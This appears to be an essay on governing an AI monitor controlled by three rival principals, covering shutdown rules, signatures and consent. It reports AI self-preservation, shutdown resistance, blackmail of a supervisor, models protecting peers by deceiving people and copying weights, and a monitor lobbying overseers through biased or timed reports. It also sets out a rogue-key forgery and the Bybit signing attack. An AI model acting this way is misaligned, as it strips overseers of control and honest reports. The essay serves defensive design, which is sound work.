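Whether unanimity makes lobbying more tempting depends on whether the monitor's risk grows with each principal it approaches. Suppose the risk of getting caught is as bad for the monitor as losing 20% of the value of staying on, however many principals it lobbies. A 10% chance of success with a single principal isn't worth that risk, but a 27% chance with three principals is. If each approach instead carries a separate risk as bad as losing 8% of that value, the monitor already has a reason to lobby a single principal. Unanimity then gives it more people to try, but doesn't make the first attempt more attractive.

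*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem by Thornley that ignores such costs. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make somebody more or less likely to press it. Under six assumptions about its preferences, the agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between what it expects if the button is pressed and what it expects if it isn't. If it expects to do better by continuing, it will reliably try to prevent the press, however small the difference. In the earlier illustration, where each principal consents to a needed shutdown with probability 0.9, a monitor that lobbies no one is shut down 72.9% of the time. Lobbying one principal with *s* = 0.1 cuts this to 65.6%, and lobbying all three cuts it to 53.1%.

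### Favours, selective reports and suspicion

The monitor could also give a principal a reason to refuse shutdown. Suppose a fault leaves A, B and C worse off than they would be with no monitor, by 3, 1 and 2 points respectively. If the monitor biases its readings so that B gains slightly more than 1 point, B is better off keeping it and won't sign. If two signatures were enough for shutdown, the monitor would have to win over both B and C by giving them slightly more than 3 points in total. If one signature were enough, it would have to win over all three, which would take slightly more than 6. The monitor doesn't have to propose a deal, since B only has to notice that recent findings have been in its favour.

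True reports can have the same effect if they are well timed. If the monitor tells A about unexplained construction at one of B's sites in the week that B and C propose a shutdown, A will want to keep watching.

The monitor can get A to block a shutdown even if A doesn't trust it, as long as A trusts B and C less. A may conclude that B and C want the monitor off so that they can cheat, and A may be right. An honest monitor would therefore sometimes have to raise the same suspicion, which makes the tactic hard to detect.

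Something similar could happen even if the monitor had no wish to survive. The principals would fix the faults that hurt everybody, but a principal who benefited from a fault would block its repair. After some years, most of the known faults left in the monitor would be ones that some principal wanted to keep.

### Drift within the range that unanimity protects

Governments have had this problem with human institutions. In the European Union, member governments delegate work to bodies such as the Commission, which carries out joint policies, and the Court of Justice, which interprets them. Political scientists call the governments principals and these bodies their agents. Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, explains that principals must usually make a positive decision to punish an agent. The agent can therefore exploit their disagreements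 and follow its own preferences, as long as it doesn't provoke enough of them to vote against it. Pollack calls revising the agent's treaty mandate the "nuclear option" because it is very effective but needs unanimous agreement.

*The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union* (Tsebelis and Garrett, 2001) models how far such an agent can go. The model places seven governments on a line from the one that wants the least European integration to the one that wants the most. The Commission or the Court acts first, and the governments can then overrule it with new legislation. If this takes unanimity, they can't overturn any result between the positions of governments 1 and 7. If it takes five votes, the range they can't overturn shrinks to the positions between governments 3 and 5. If it takes a simple majority, only a result at government 4's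 position is safe.

The line could measure how strictly the monitor treats ambiguous evidence. At 0 it reports a breach only when the proof is conclusive, and at 1 it reports every unexplained rise in power use. Suppose A's ideal is 0.2, B's is 0.5 and C's is 0.9, and each principal prefers positions closer to its ideal. Anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, a stricter monitor is worse for A and a more lenient one is worse for C, so no correction gets all three signatures. Under majority rule, only 0.5 is stable. A and B would move a monitor at 0.7 back towards 0.5, and B and C would do the same for one at 0.3.

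Now suppose that the principals set the monitor to 0.5 and it becomes slightly stricter each month. Every step takes it further from A and B, who object, and closer to C, who refuses to sign a correction. When it reaches 0.9, it is 0.7 away from A's ideal and exactly at C's. If it went on to 1, C would also want it to be less strict and would accept any setting between 0.8 and 1, so A and B could press for a correction to just above 0.8. A monitor that optimized for strictness would therefore do best to stop at 0.9, where C would block any change.

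A separate shutdown rule can narrow this range. Suppose A would rather have no monitor than one above 0.6, and B feels the same above 0.8. If two signatures are enough for shutdown, A and B can switch the monitor off once it passes 0.8, or threaten to do so to get C to sign a correction. If shutdown must be unanimous, they can't make that threat.

The signed weights don't prevent this kind of drift, because they fix the model but not the situations it has to judge. As new chips blur the difference between training and ordinary use, the same weights may produce stricter or more lenient findings. Fritz Scharpf identified a similar problem in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988). If governments can't agree when they first negotiate a joint policy, they don't get one. Once they have adopted a policy and can't leave, failure to agree keeps it in force, so under unanimity a single member who still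 prefers it can preserve a policy that no longer fits its circumstances.

Scharpf's main example is the European Community's farm policy, which guaranteed farmers prices far above those on the world market. Its subsidies grew from more than 6 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984, partly to buy unwanted food. Britain and West Germany got limited reforms only when the Community ran short of money and needed every member's consent to raise more. In *The Joint‐Decision Trap Revisited* (2006), Scharpf judged the original analysis basically valid but simplified, and said it needed a similar account of bodies such as the European Central Bank and the Court, which make policy without political negotiation. The monitor would be more like those bodies than like a farm policy.

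One objection to the EU model is that principals can limit an agent's freedom in advance. Tsebelis and Garrett reply that the principals also have to agree on the limits, which is again hardest under unanimity. This difficulty matters less for A, B and C before they switch the monitor on, since any of them can still withdraw. They should write detailed rules for ambiguous evidence then, because every later clarification will help one of them and hurt another.

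The model also understates the governments' power. It assumes that an agent's decisions bind them unless they overturn those decisions, but Tsebelis and Garrett note that governments sometimes disobey the Court, and that the Court seems reluctant to intrude on matters governments regard as central to their sovereignty. A's right to leave could restrain the monitor in the same way. Stone Sweet and Sandholtz, in *A Comment on Tsebelis and Garrett*, object that the article delivers much less than the unified model of EU politics it claims to offer. This is a serious criticism of the article as an account of the EU, but the three-principal example needs only its voting logic.

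### Do present models resist shutdown?

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025. As Thorstad describes them, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, they told the model that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

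Clearer orders greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, GPT-5's resistance rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's fell only to 72%. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when the instruction explained that shutdown mattered even if it interfered with the task. Its rate was 2% when the order took priority over "literally any other instruction".

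The placement of the order mattered as well as its wording. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on stopping AI agents, notes that most models became more likely to resist when Schlatter and colleagues moved the order into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above anything a user types. A, B and C might have thought the system prompt was the natural place for their shutdown rule.

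Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from this that future systems will resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. Nothing harmful depended on the task, it was only one task, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. The fourth reason is a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, who told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen. These instructions eliminated the resistance, even when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them. The models may have resisted only because they were trying to finish their maths problems.

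If unclear priorities cause resistance, that is only partly reassuring for a jointly controlled system. A, B and C can write clear priorities for an order that all three sign. But the system will also receive orders with only one or two signatures, which conflict with its duty to carry on, and it will have been trained to put that duty first. The experiment by Schlatter and colleagues included no such orders, so it can't show whether a model would distinguish them from orders that all three sign.

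*ShutdownMod* (2026) uses a broader design, which answers Thorstad's complaint about relying on a single task. It inserts shutdown requests into coding work by seven models. Each of its three datasets has 50 tasks or recorded sessions, and each of these is tested with six shutdown scenarios at ten sampled positions, for a total of 3,000 requests per model in each dataset. The study records the model's response to each request and blocks any task command the model then proposes. It therefore measures what a model chooses immediately after the request, but not whether the model would stay off or what it would do if it had a week to change its overseers' minds.

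Thorstad also describes a different experiment that is closer to lobbying. Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails suggesting that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. If shutdown required three governments to agree, blackmailing one such official in one of them could be enough to prevent it. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reports that Anthropic tested sixteen models and found similar behaviour in models from several developers, but said it had not seen this behaviour in actual use of Claude.

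These scenarios show what models can do under pressure, but they are weak evidence of how often models would do it in ordinary work. *The Law of Stop* cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which shutdown resistance appeared at a rate of about 16%, making it one of the rarest kinds of misaligned motive in the benchmark. A tendency of that size could still matter in a monitor that ran for years.

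### Do models protect themselves or each other from replacement?

A monitor would be more likely to argue that its replacement was a mistake than to break a shutdown script. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test for this. The test gives a model the same performance figures twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate to replace it. It counts how often the role changes the model's answer, so that the model judges the improvement too small to justify switching in the first role but large enough in the second.

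A, B and C could run this test on their monitor with real data about a proposed successor. A high rate would be a good reason not to ask the monitor for advice about its own replacement. It wouldn't prove that the monitor wanted to survive, since a model may just argue for whatever role it has been given.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models deliberately trained to argue for their own continuation by pointing out what a shutdown would lose, such as accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. In each of 36 test scenarios, another model talked with them for up to eight turns, and a judge scored the conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. One conversation, with a university help-desk assistant facing an account migration, scored 8. The assistant clearly argued for keeping itself but didn't refuse or deceive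 anyone. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the result doesn't show how common the behaviour is. It does show that a model can lobby against its own shutdown without breaking a rule against lying or disobeying.

Models may also protect one another. Rogelberg reports on a working paper in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. The researchers say that models deceived people, disabled shutdown mechanisms and copied the other model's weights elsewhere. They suggest that the models may be imitating how people protect one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Rogelberg gives no rates, so it is hard to tell how strong the tendency is. If it is real, the copies of a shared system at different sites might protect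 each other from shutdown, and an AI that advises C might be reluctant to recommend shutting the monitor down.

### How persuasive are AI systems?

Lobbying by the monitor is dangerous only if the monitor is persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI shifted their views by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, 5.6 more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking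 to a human, depending on the kind of persuader.

The AI's advantage also held for donations in another experiment, where participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Its conversations contained about 37 checkable claims each. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number fell to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell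 which claims were false.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. If A, B and C voted on shutdown every month and each vote were independent of the others, a monitor with *s* = 0.1 would have a 2% chance of surviving three in a row. But the monitor talks to its principals every day, so it could renew its influence before each vote.

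None of these figures can be used as *s* in the survival formula. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and the AI argued for public policies and a charity, not for its own survival. A government would have staff who could check the monitor's claims and officials who disagreed with one another. Expertise might not help much, though, since the AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Even a small improvement in persuasion matters under unanimity, since raising *s* from 0.10 to 0.15 raises the AI's chance of survival with three principals from 27% to 39%.

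### Countermeasures

Making the monitor indifferent to the vote would remove its incentive to lobby. Under the utility-indifference formula, its expected score would be the same whether or not all three principals signed, so it would gain nothing by changing C's mind. The formula has known faults, and it also wouldn't prevent drift. A monitor may move from 0.5 to 0.9 because that way of doing its work scores highest, even if avoiding shutdown plays no part.

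Another approach is to reject Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button as long as the results are the same. Thorstad notes that some natural responses to the theorem do this. The monitor would then treat interference with the vote as bad in itself. Thorstad also compares agents to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. That trait would be good once a joint order arrives, but the monitor might still act beforehand to keep the order from arriving.

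Because both ideas depend on successful training, the principals should also limit the monitor's opportunities to influence them. The monitor already has to give all three the same reports at the same time, and a fixed schedule would also stop it from timing a report to alarm A in the week of a vote. Pollack's study gives some support for keeping principals well informed. The EU's bodies had little influence in the negotiations that led to the Treaty of Amsterdam, because the governments had plenty of information about the issues. Pollack warns that these bodies are far more powerful in everyday business, where the governments know less.

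Sending every principal the same report leaves two problems. The monitor can still write the report to frighten one reader, and it can't send confidential findings about A's chips to B and C. The principals could have the monitor report confidential findings on a fixed form with no room for commentary, and have an outside auditor compare the forms for signs of favouritism.

They could also restrict what the monitor says about its own continuation. Banning phrases such as "I would like to continue" wouldn't achieve much. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, one set of training examples removed the model's personal stake, but the answers still recommended keeping the model and listed the practical losses. A better rule would stop the monitor from making any recommendation about its shutdown, correction or replacement. If the principals needed to know what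 they would lose, it could answer their written questions in a few sentences that all three could read. Of these measures, limiting length and speed has the best experimental support, although it only reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of a very good human persuader. Another drawback is that a monitor with an urgent and complicated warning might need more than fifty words.

To limit drift, A, B and C could agree that the monitor's rules for ambiguous evidence return to their original settings every year unless all three approve the newer ones. C could then no longer protect a strict monitor by refusing to sign. However, any principal could bring back outdated rules by withholding approval.

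Each principal should also have advisers who get their information independently of the monitor, including someone whose job is to argue for shutdown. If the advisers are AI systems, they should come from different developers and be shown in testing to recommend shutting down another model. Rogelberg's report suggests that using different models may not be enough, so some of the advisers should be human.

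Advisers help more if they can order a shutdown themselves. Suppose each state has two offices, either of which can sign a shutdown order for it. To avoid shutdown, the monitor then has to persuade both offices in at least one state. If it has an independent 10% chance of persuading each office, its chance of survival falls from 27% to 3%. Wrong shutdowns become more likely, since either office could sign by mistake. With the earlier error rate of 5% per signer, the chance that all three states wrongly order a shutdown rises from about 0.01% to 0.09%. That increase seems worth accepting if the offices judge independently, but two offices of one government often share the same evidence and always share its interests. If A profits from the monitor's fault, both of A's offices may refuse to sign without any persuasion.

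## Telling real consent from forged, coerced or misinformed consent

Even if the monitor never tries to influence anyone, an order with three valid signatures may not have the consent of A, B and C. Something about a signature can be false in at least five ways:

| What is false | Example | Sign that reveals it | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signature | C produces an approval for the whole group without A or B | A's own records show no such signing | Make every principal prove that it controls the key it registers |
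| The signer's identity | A thief signs with A's key | An approval appears that none of A's officials gave | Keep the key in signing hardware and let A cancel during a waiting period |
| The signer's freedom | Somebody threatens the family of A's minister | A suddenly reverses its position and nobody can reach the minister | Divide A's approval among officials in different places |
| The signer's understanding | The minister signs a different file from the one A tested | The hash on the signing device doesn't match the one A's testers computed | Give each principal its own software for testing and signing |
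| The signer's authority | The minister signs after a coup has removed the government | Two offices both claim to speak for A | Agree beforehand on who may replace A's signers |

Cryptography can deal with the first problem almost completely. The other four are compatible with a perfect signature.

### Forging a combined signature

If the authorization check tests three separate signatures against three stored public keys, C can't sign for A without A's private key. Combining the keys into one, so the check stores only that key, could let C forge A's consent.

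In many signature schemes, a private key is a secret number *x*, and the public key is *X* = *xG*, where *G* is a fixed public value. Anyone can compute *X* from *x*, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from *X* to *x*. Public keys can be added together, and whoever knows the secret number behind the total can sign for it. A naive scheme therefore uses the total as the group's key:

*X* = *X*<sub>A</sub> + *X*<sub>B</sub> + *X*<sub>C</sub>

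If all three choose their keys honestly, none of them knows the secret behind the total, so they have to sign together. But suppose that A and B announce their keys first. C picks a secret number *c* and announces *X*<sub>C</sub> = *cG* − *X*<sub>A</sub> − *X*<sub>B</sub>. The group key is then

*X* = *X*<sub>A</sub> + *X*<sub>B</sub> + (*cG* − *X*<sub>A</sub> − *X*<sub>B</sub>) = *cG*.

C knows *c*, so it can sign for the whole group alone. With ordinary numbers in place of keys, A might announce 30 and B 45. If C wants the total to be 20, it announces −55.

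Cryptographers call this a *rogue-key attack*. The check can't detect it later, because C's forgeries are valid signatures under the group key. But C doesn't know the private number behind the key it announced, since calculating that number would require A's and B's private numbers. So C can't sign anything with that key alone.

One standard fix, *proof of possession*, requires each principal to sign a message with its own key when it registers the key, which C could not do. Each principal must also give this proof whenever it replaces its key, because it always announces the new key after the others have announced theirs.

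The other fix, used in a scheme called MuSig, multiplies each key by a weight before adding them:

*X* = *w*<sub>A</sub>*X*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>*X*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>C</sub>*X*<sub>C</sub>

Each weight is a hash of the full list of keys together with the key it multiplies. To cancel out A's and B's keys, C would need to know the weights before choosing its own key, but the weights depend on C's key. If C adjusts its key to fit the weights, all three weights change unpredictably, so no separate proof is needed.

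### Stolen keys and threatened signers

A thief who has A's key can sign as A, and A has only the three-day wait before a new version takes effect to notice and cancel. The wait helps only if the thief can't block the cancellation, so A should keep the means to cancel in a different place from the signing key.

Coercion is harder to define. If B and C threaten A with sanctions until it signs, A is under pressure, but its government has still weighed the costs and made a decision. If A, B and C refused to count such consent, hardly any agreement between rival states would qualify. A threat against the family of the minister who signs for A is different, because the signature is no evidence of what A's government has decided. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a similar distinction. It gives no legal effect to consent obtained by coercing a state's representative, and it voids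 treaties obtained by unlawful threats of force against the state itself, but it doesn't mention economic pressure.

A can protect its officials by requiring several of them to approve, which makes each one less worth threatening. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of coercing any given official. Requiring any three of five officials in different cities, rather than a single official, cuts the chance of a coerced approval from 20% to about 6%, assuming each threat succeeds or fails independently. A can also still give its approval when two officials are ill or out of reach. The arrangement gives little protection against A's own security service, which could threaten all five at once.

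An official under threat could also send a secret distress signal by entering a second PIN, which makes the device produce a signature that looks normal but that the check treats as a refusal. But the person making the threat may notice after three days that nothing has happened. A could also abuse the signal to secretly block a shutdown it appeared to approve, then blame an unknown blackmailer if B and C found out.

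### The Bybit theft

Authorized people can also sign freely and still approve the wrong thing. This happened on 21 February 2025 at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. Bybit kept reserves in a wallet that needed three approvals for each transaction, and it collected them through a website called Safe{Wallet}. The theft went as follows:

1. On 4 February, attackers got into the laptop of a Safe{Wallet} developer, who had downloaded a software project that probably came from them. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes the wallet team's finding that they then hijacked login tokens to get past its multi-factor authentication.
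2. The attackers added code to the website. It did nothing unless one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transaction from the targeted wallet.
3. Bybit started a routine transfer. When a signer approved it, the code replaced the transaction with another one, sent that to the signer's device, and restored the original details after the device had signed. The other signers therefore probably saw the routine transfer on the website too.
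4. The replacement looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but it changed the stored address that determined which program controlled the wallet. Once they had three signatures, the attackers submitted the transaction themselves. The wallet then ran their program, which let them empty it.
5. Two minutes after the theft, the malicious code disappeared from the website, according to the investigation by the security firm Sygnia that Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, describes.

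The account of the code and the transaction comes from *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), which puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts it at about $1.5 billion.

In a press release, Bybit (2025) reported that two outside firms had found no sign of a break-in to its systems. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation reported that outside researchers had found no flaws in the wallet's contracts or source code. Both organisations had an interest in clearing themselves, but their accounts agree. The signatures were real, and the wallet counted them correctly.

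The signers could in principle have noticed the change on their own devices. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last to sign and said that he hadn't checked the transaction on his device. But checking might not have helped much, because, as Rivas and colleagues show, a device that displayed the transaction would have shown long strings of characters. The most important difference from a normal transfer was a 1 instead of a 0 in one field, and Bybit had deliberately approved a similar transaction on 14 January. The Block describes an earlier theft of $50 million from Radiant Capital that used the same trick. Radiant's developers saw a familiar Safe{Wallet} page while their devices signed something else.

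### Signing a change that few people can read

Bybit's signers in effect approved new software for their wallet when they thought they were approving a payment. A, B and C have an even harder job, because their file contains billions of numbers that nobody can interpret by reading. Each signer will rely on a summary such as "corrects the readings from B's new chips", and that summary can be false even if nobody has tampered with the signer's screen.

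The principals should check separately that the file they are signing is the one their experts tested and that it does what its summary claims. They can largely solve the first problem by having A's testers compute the hash on a computer that isn't connected to the signing system and read it out to the minister, who compares it with the hash on the signing device. The hash doesn't help with the second problem, since three principals can all sign the correct hash of a sabotaged monitor.

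For the second problem, the principals could run the old and new versions on the same ten thousand recorded logs and list every finding that changed. An official can read this list without understanding the weights. If the repair is supposed to affect only B's new chips, a changed finding about A's largest data centre needs an explanation. But a saboteur could train the monitor to overlook a site only when a particular pattern appears in its logs, and the test would probably miss this unless the pattern was in the recorded logs.

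All of Bybit's signers relied on the same website, so tampering with it deceived them all. Suppose that each principal has a 30% chance of noticing a bad file. If all three use the same tool and notice the same things, unanimity blocks the file 30% of the time. If they use different tools and notice independently, at least one of them refuses 66% of the time. Under a 2-of-3 rule, two principals would have to notice, which happens 22% of the time unless the first one warns the others. Unanimity is therefore a good defence against deception only if A, B and C examine the change separately.

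Rivas and colleagues also criticise Bybit for using a wallet that could do much more than Bybit needed. A simpler wallet could have allowed only transfers and described them in readable terms. They suggest that an internal service checking transactions against fixed policies might also have stopped the theft. Likewise, the monitor's format for routine updates should not allow changes to the consent rule or the list of signers. Those changes should need a separate format, so that nobody can disguise them as routine updates.

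Prevention matters more for the monitor than for a wallet. After a wallet theft, a court can order a freeze on the stolen assets, as Bybit (2026) announced in August 2026 that one had done. If A, B and C discover that they approved a sabotaged monitor, they can reinstall the old one, but they can't undo any training that somebody carried out undetected in the meantime.

### What recent proposals check

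Two proposals from September 2026 set out stricter rules for approvals. In one, *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) describes the *Accountability Proof Block*, a record used when an AI agent has stopped because it can't rely on its own monitoring and a person must decide whether it may resume. The record contains the system's evidence about the stoppage, the person's decision, and a signature that covers both, so nobody can attach an old decision to new evidence.

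In the Multi-Principal version, *k* different people sign the same evidence and decision, and setting *k* to the number of registered people gives unanimity. The check tests whether each signature is valid, whether the signer was registered and not yet removed, and whether the approval is recent. It also records each event's unique number and rejects an approval whose number it has already accepted. This stops a *replay*, in which somebody submits a genuine approval a second time.

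Fernandez tested the multi-signer version on 7,000 events in seven scenarios, and each had the expected result. In 2,000 attempts, an attacker who held one key never passed a check that required two. A replay test submitted the same approval 1,000 times. Without the unique number, the check accepted every submission because all were recent enough, but with it, the check accepted only the first. The designer ran these tests on their own code, and most of the results confirm what cryptographers already knew about the signature scheme. But the replay test shows that a check without the unique number can verify every signature and still let someone reuse an approval during the five minutes it counts as recent.

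The other proposal is a draft by Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It has no standing as a standard and expires on 10 March 2027. The draft includes these rules:

- Every signature covers the hash of one exact action.
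- Every signer appears on a list of people entitled to approve that action.
- Nobody signs twice, and nobody approves their own request.
- No two signatures come from the same key, even under different names.
- All signatures fall within a set period, by default 15 minutes.
- The check gets the list and the threshold from a trusted source, never from whoever submits the approvals.

The time limit gives an attacker who has already obtained A's signature less time to get the others. Fifteen minutes would be too short for A, B and C to test new weights, so they would have to finish testing before anyone signed. According to the draft, signers could also backdate their signatures, since its method compares only the times they claim. Somebody with a key that A had cancelled could then date a signature to the day before the cancellation. The monitor should therefore use its own record of when each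 signature arrived.

In an earlier version of the draft, each request included a hash of the previous request, which was supposed to let people prove that they had signed in a particular order. But somebody could prepare all the requests in advance and collect the signatures in reverse. In the current version, each person signs a hash of the previous person's completed signature. This proves that the later signature depends on the earlier one, but not that the later signer looked at the earlier signature.

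Schrock acknowledges that the rules don't detect people who conspire, one person with several registered identities, or threats against all the required signers. A dishonest coordinator may show each signer a different description. Requiring more signers can weaken scrutiny, because each may assume that somebody else has read the file. The draft suggests recording how long each person spent on the request, since an approval seconds after opening it suggests that the signer didn't review it. Similarly, if a secret is split among the principals, combining enough shares proves that somebody had the shares, but not that several people considered the change.

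Fernandez similarly says that the basic design does not protect against stolen keys. The record shows which registered person made a decision, but not whether that person was entitled to make it.

Both proposals count people, but the monitor has to count principals. Three officials from A's government may hold three different keys, but together they can give only A's consent, which is one of the three required. A, B and C would therefore need to register which principal each official signs for.

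They also shouldn't copy how the proposals handle doubtful cases. Schrock calls refusal the only safe default whenever anything is unclear, and in Fernandez's design the agent stays stopped until someone approves. That is sensible when approval lets a machine act, but when A, B and C order a shutdown, refusing because one record is unreadable leaves the machine running. If a shutdown order is damaged, the system should at least request new signatures immediately, without a new waiting period.

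### Who speaks for a principal

Suppose a general overthrows A's government and seizes its signing devices, while the former prime minister sets up a government in exile. The general's signature is valid, voluntary and well informed, but the two governments dispute whether it is A's.

A, B and C could agree that whoever holds A's key speaks for A. This keeps the check simple, but it rewards a general who seizes the key in a coup. They could instead let B and C decide which government to recognise, but B and C could then get around A's veto by recognising whichever claimant would sign, just as they could if they could replace A's key share. Letting a court or another outside body decide avoids this, but that body would gain some power over the monitor and may take years to decide. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, for example, the United Nations deferred its decision on who represented the country,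 which left the previous government's ambassador in place.

The best compromise is probably to treat shutdown differently from changes to the weights, the keys and the consent rule. A well-founded report of a coup could suspend those changes, since a bad one might give one side lasting control. If shutdown takes only two signatures, B and C could still switch the monitor off. To keep them from inventing a coup to freeze A's vote, the original agreement should define what counts as evidence and how long the suspension lasts.

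A can make a takeover harder by dividing its approval between institutions such as the executive, the legislature and a regulator. The general would then need to control all of them, and B and C could treat any disagreement among them as a warning that something was wrong. The check must also cover approvals that are waiting to take effect. If A signed a change on Monday and lost its government on Tuesday, it would be safer to confirm on Thursday that the approval still stood than to install the change because the signature was valid on Monday.

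A merger can give one principal control of two votes. Suppose the principals are companies A, B and C, and B buys C. Their officials are still different people with different keys, so they still satisfy any rule requiring distinct signers. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the merged company can approve anything without A. Little changes if approval must be unanimous, because A and the merged company each have a veto. This is a strong reason to require unanimity for anything that could be used against one principal. The same problem could arise between states if B annexed C or installed a friendly government there.

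The agreement could count principals under common control as one. If B and C came under common control, a rule that any two of A, B and C can approve a shutdown would become 2-of-2. If each remaining principal independently consents to a needed shutdown with probability 0.9, the chance of approval falls from 97.2% to 81%. A would also have a reason to allege common control whenever B and C voted together, so the definition has to rest on facts such as majority ownership. That definition won't cover a secret deal between B and C, which the check can't distinguish from ordinary agreement.

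### Should the AI judge whether consent is genuine?

The monitor may have a lot of information that the check lacks. It might read that A's minister is under house arrest, or notice that A has approved a change it opposed for years. A, B and C could therefore ask it to carry out an order only if it believes the consent is real.

The main evidence for keeping the decision mechanical comes from robotics. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot with signed orders to take medicine to Station 101. On the way, its camera reads a notice telling it to deliver everything to Station 103. The new route is physically safe, so a collision check would allow it, but no authorized person has approved it. The paper's system compares each action with the signed orders. It also labels every piece of information by its source, and text from a camera can't change the destination.

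The researchers tried to divert two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B, in 240 trials. The models followed the false instructions 109 times. The fixed check rejected all 109 resulting actions, as expected of a rule that rejects everything outside the signed orders. The researchers describe these results as preliminary. For A, B and C, the more important result is how often the models accepted a false claim about what they were allowed to do. If the monitor judged consent, A could try to mislead it in the same way by planting evidence that B's signature was forged.

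A mechanical check can't catch coercion, and Chepuri and Srivastava point out that a signature doesn't show that an order is safe or correctly written. But letting a monitor judge consent gives it grounds to reject genuine orders. Suppose that one joint order in a hundred is coerced, and that the monitor rejects 90% of coerced orders and 5% of genuine ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would reject 90 coerced orders and 495 genuine ones, so about 85% of its refusals would be mistakes. Such a monitor is worth having only if carrying out a coerced order is more than 5.5 times as harmful as rejecting a genuine one.

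That ratio is plausible for a change to the weights, which could blind the monitor for years, but much less so for shutdown. These figures also assume that the monitor judges honestly. If it has any preference for staying on, it can almost always find some evidence of pressure, because rival governments rarely agree to switch off a shared system in calm circumstances. It might even sincerely conclude that their consent was coerced.

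A, B and C can get part of the benefit without giving the monitor a veto. For changes to the weights, a separate reviewer could flag suspicious consent, and this would extend the waiting period once by a few days. All three principals would see the reasons, and if they signed again from different sites, the change would go ahead. A false alarm would therefore only delay the change. The monitor should not be the reviewer because it has an interest in the result. Preferably, the reviewer would include people as well as another AI.

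Shutdown orders should skip this review. Somebody might then force all three principals to shut the monitor down, but the principals would know it was off and could restart it once the threat had passed. If C was behind the threat and refused to sign for the restart, A and B would at least know that nobody was checking C's data centres any more.

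## What happens when the principals cannot agree

Whenever a change needs more than one signature, a missing signature can block it. Suppose the monitor has a serious fault, A and B have signed an order to shut it down, and C hasn't. There are four likely reasons:

1. C can't sign, because its minister is out of reach or it has lost its key share.
2. C honestly believes that the monitor is sound.
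3. C would sign, but demands payment first.
4. C profits from the fault and won't sign for anything A and B would be willing to pay.

A and B may find the four causes hard to tell apart, since in each case they see only that C hasn't signed. C also has a reason to claim honest disagreement when it really wants money. But the causes need different remedies. A and B can help by replacing C's key share if C has lost it, but if C disagrees with them, replacing the share amounts to forging C's consent.

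### Absent principals and lost keys

The people who run the internet's Domain Name System, which translates names into numerical addresses, have had to deal with missing keys and missing people. The system's security extension, DNSSEC, lets computers check that an address is genuine. The checks depend on a root key, which the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps in safes at two sites in the United States. Every quarter, staff and outside volunteers meet at one of the sites for a ceremony to sign with the key.

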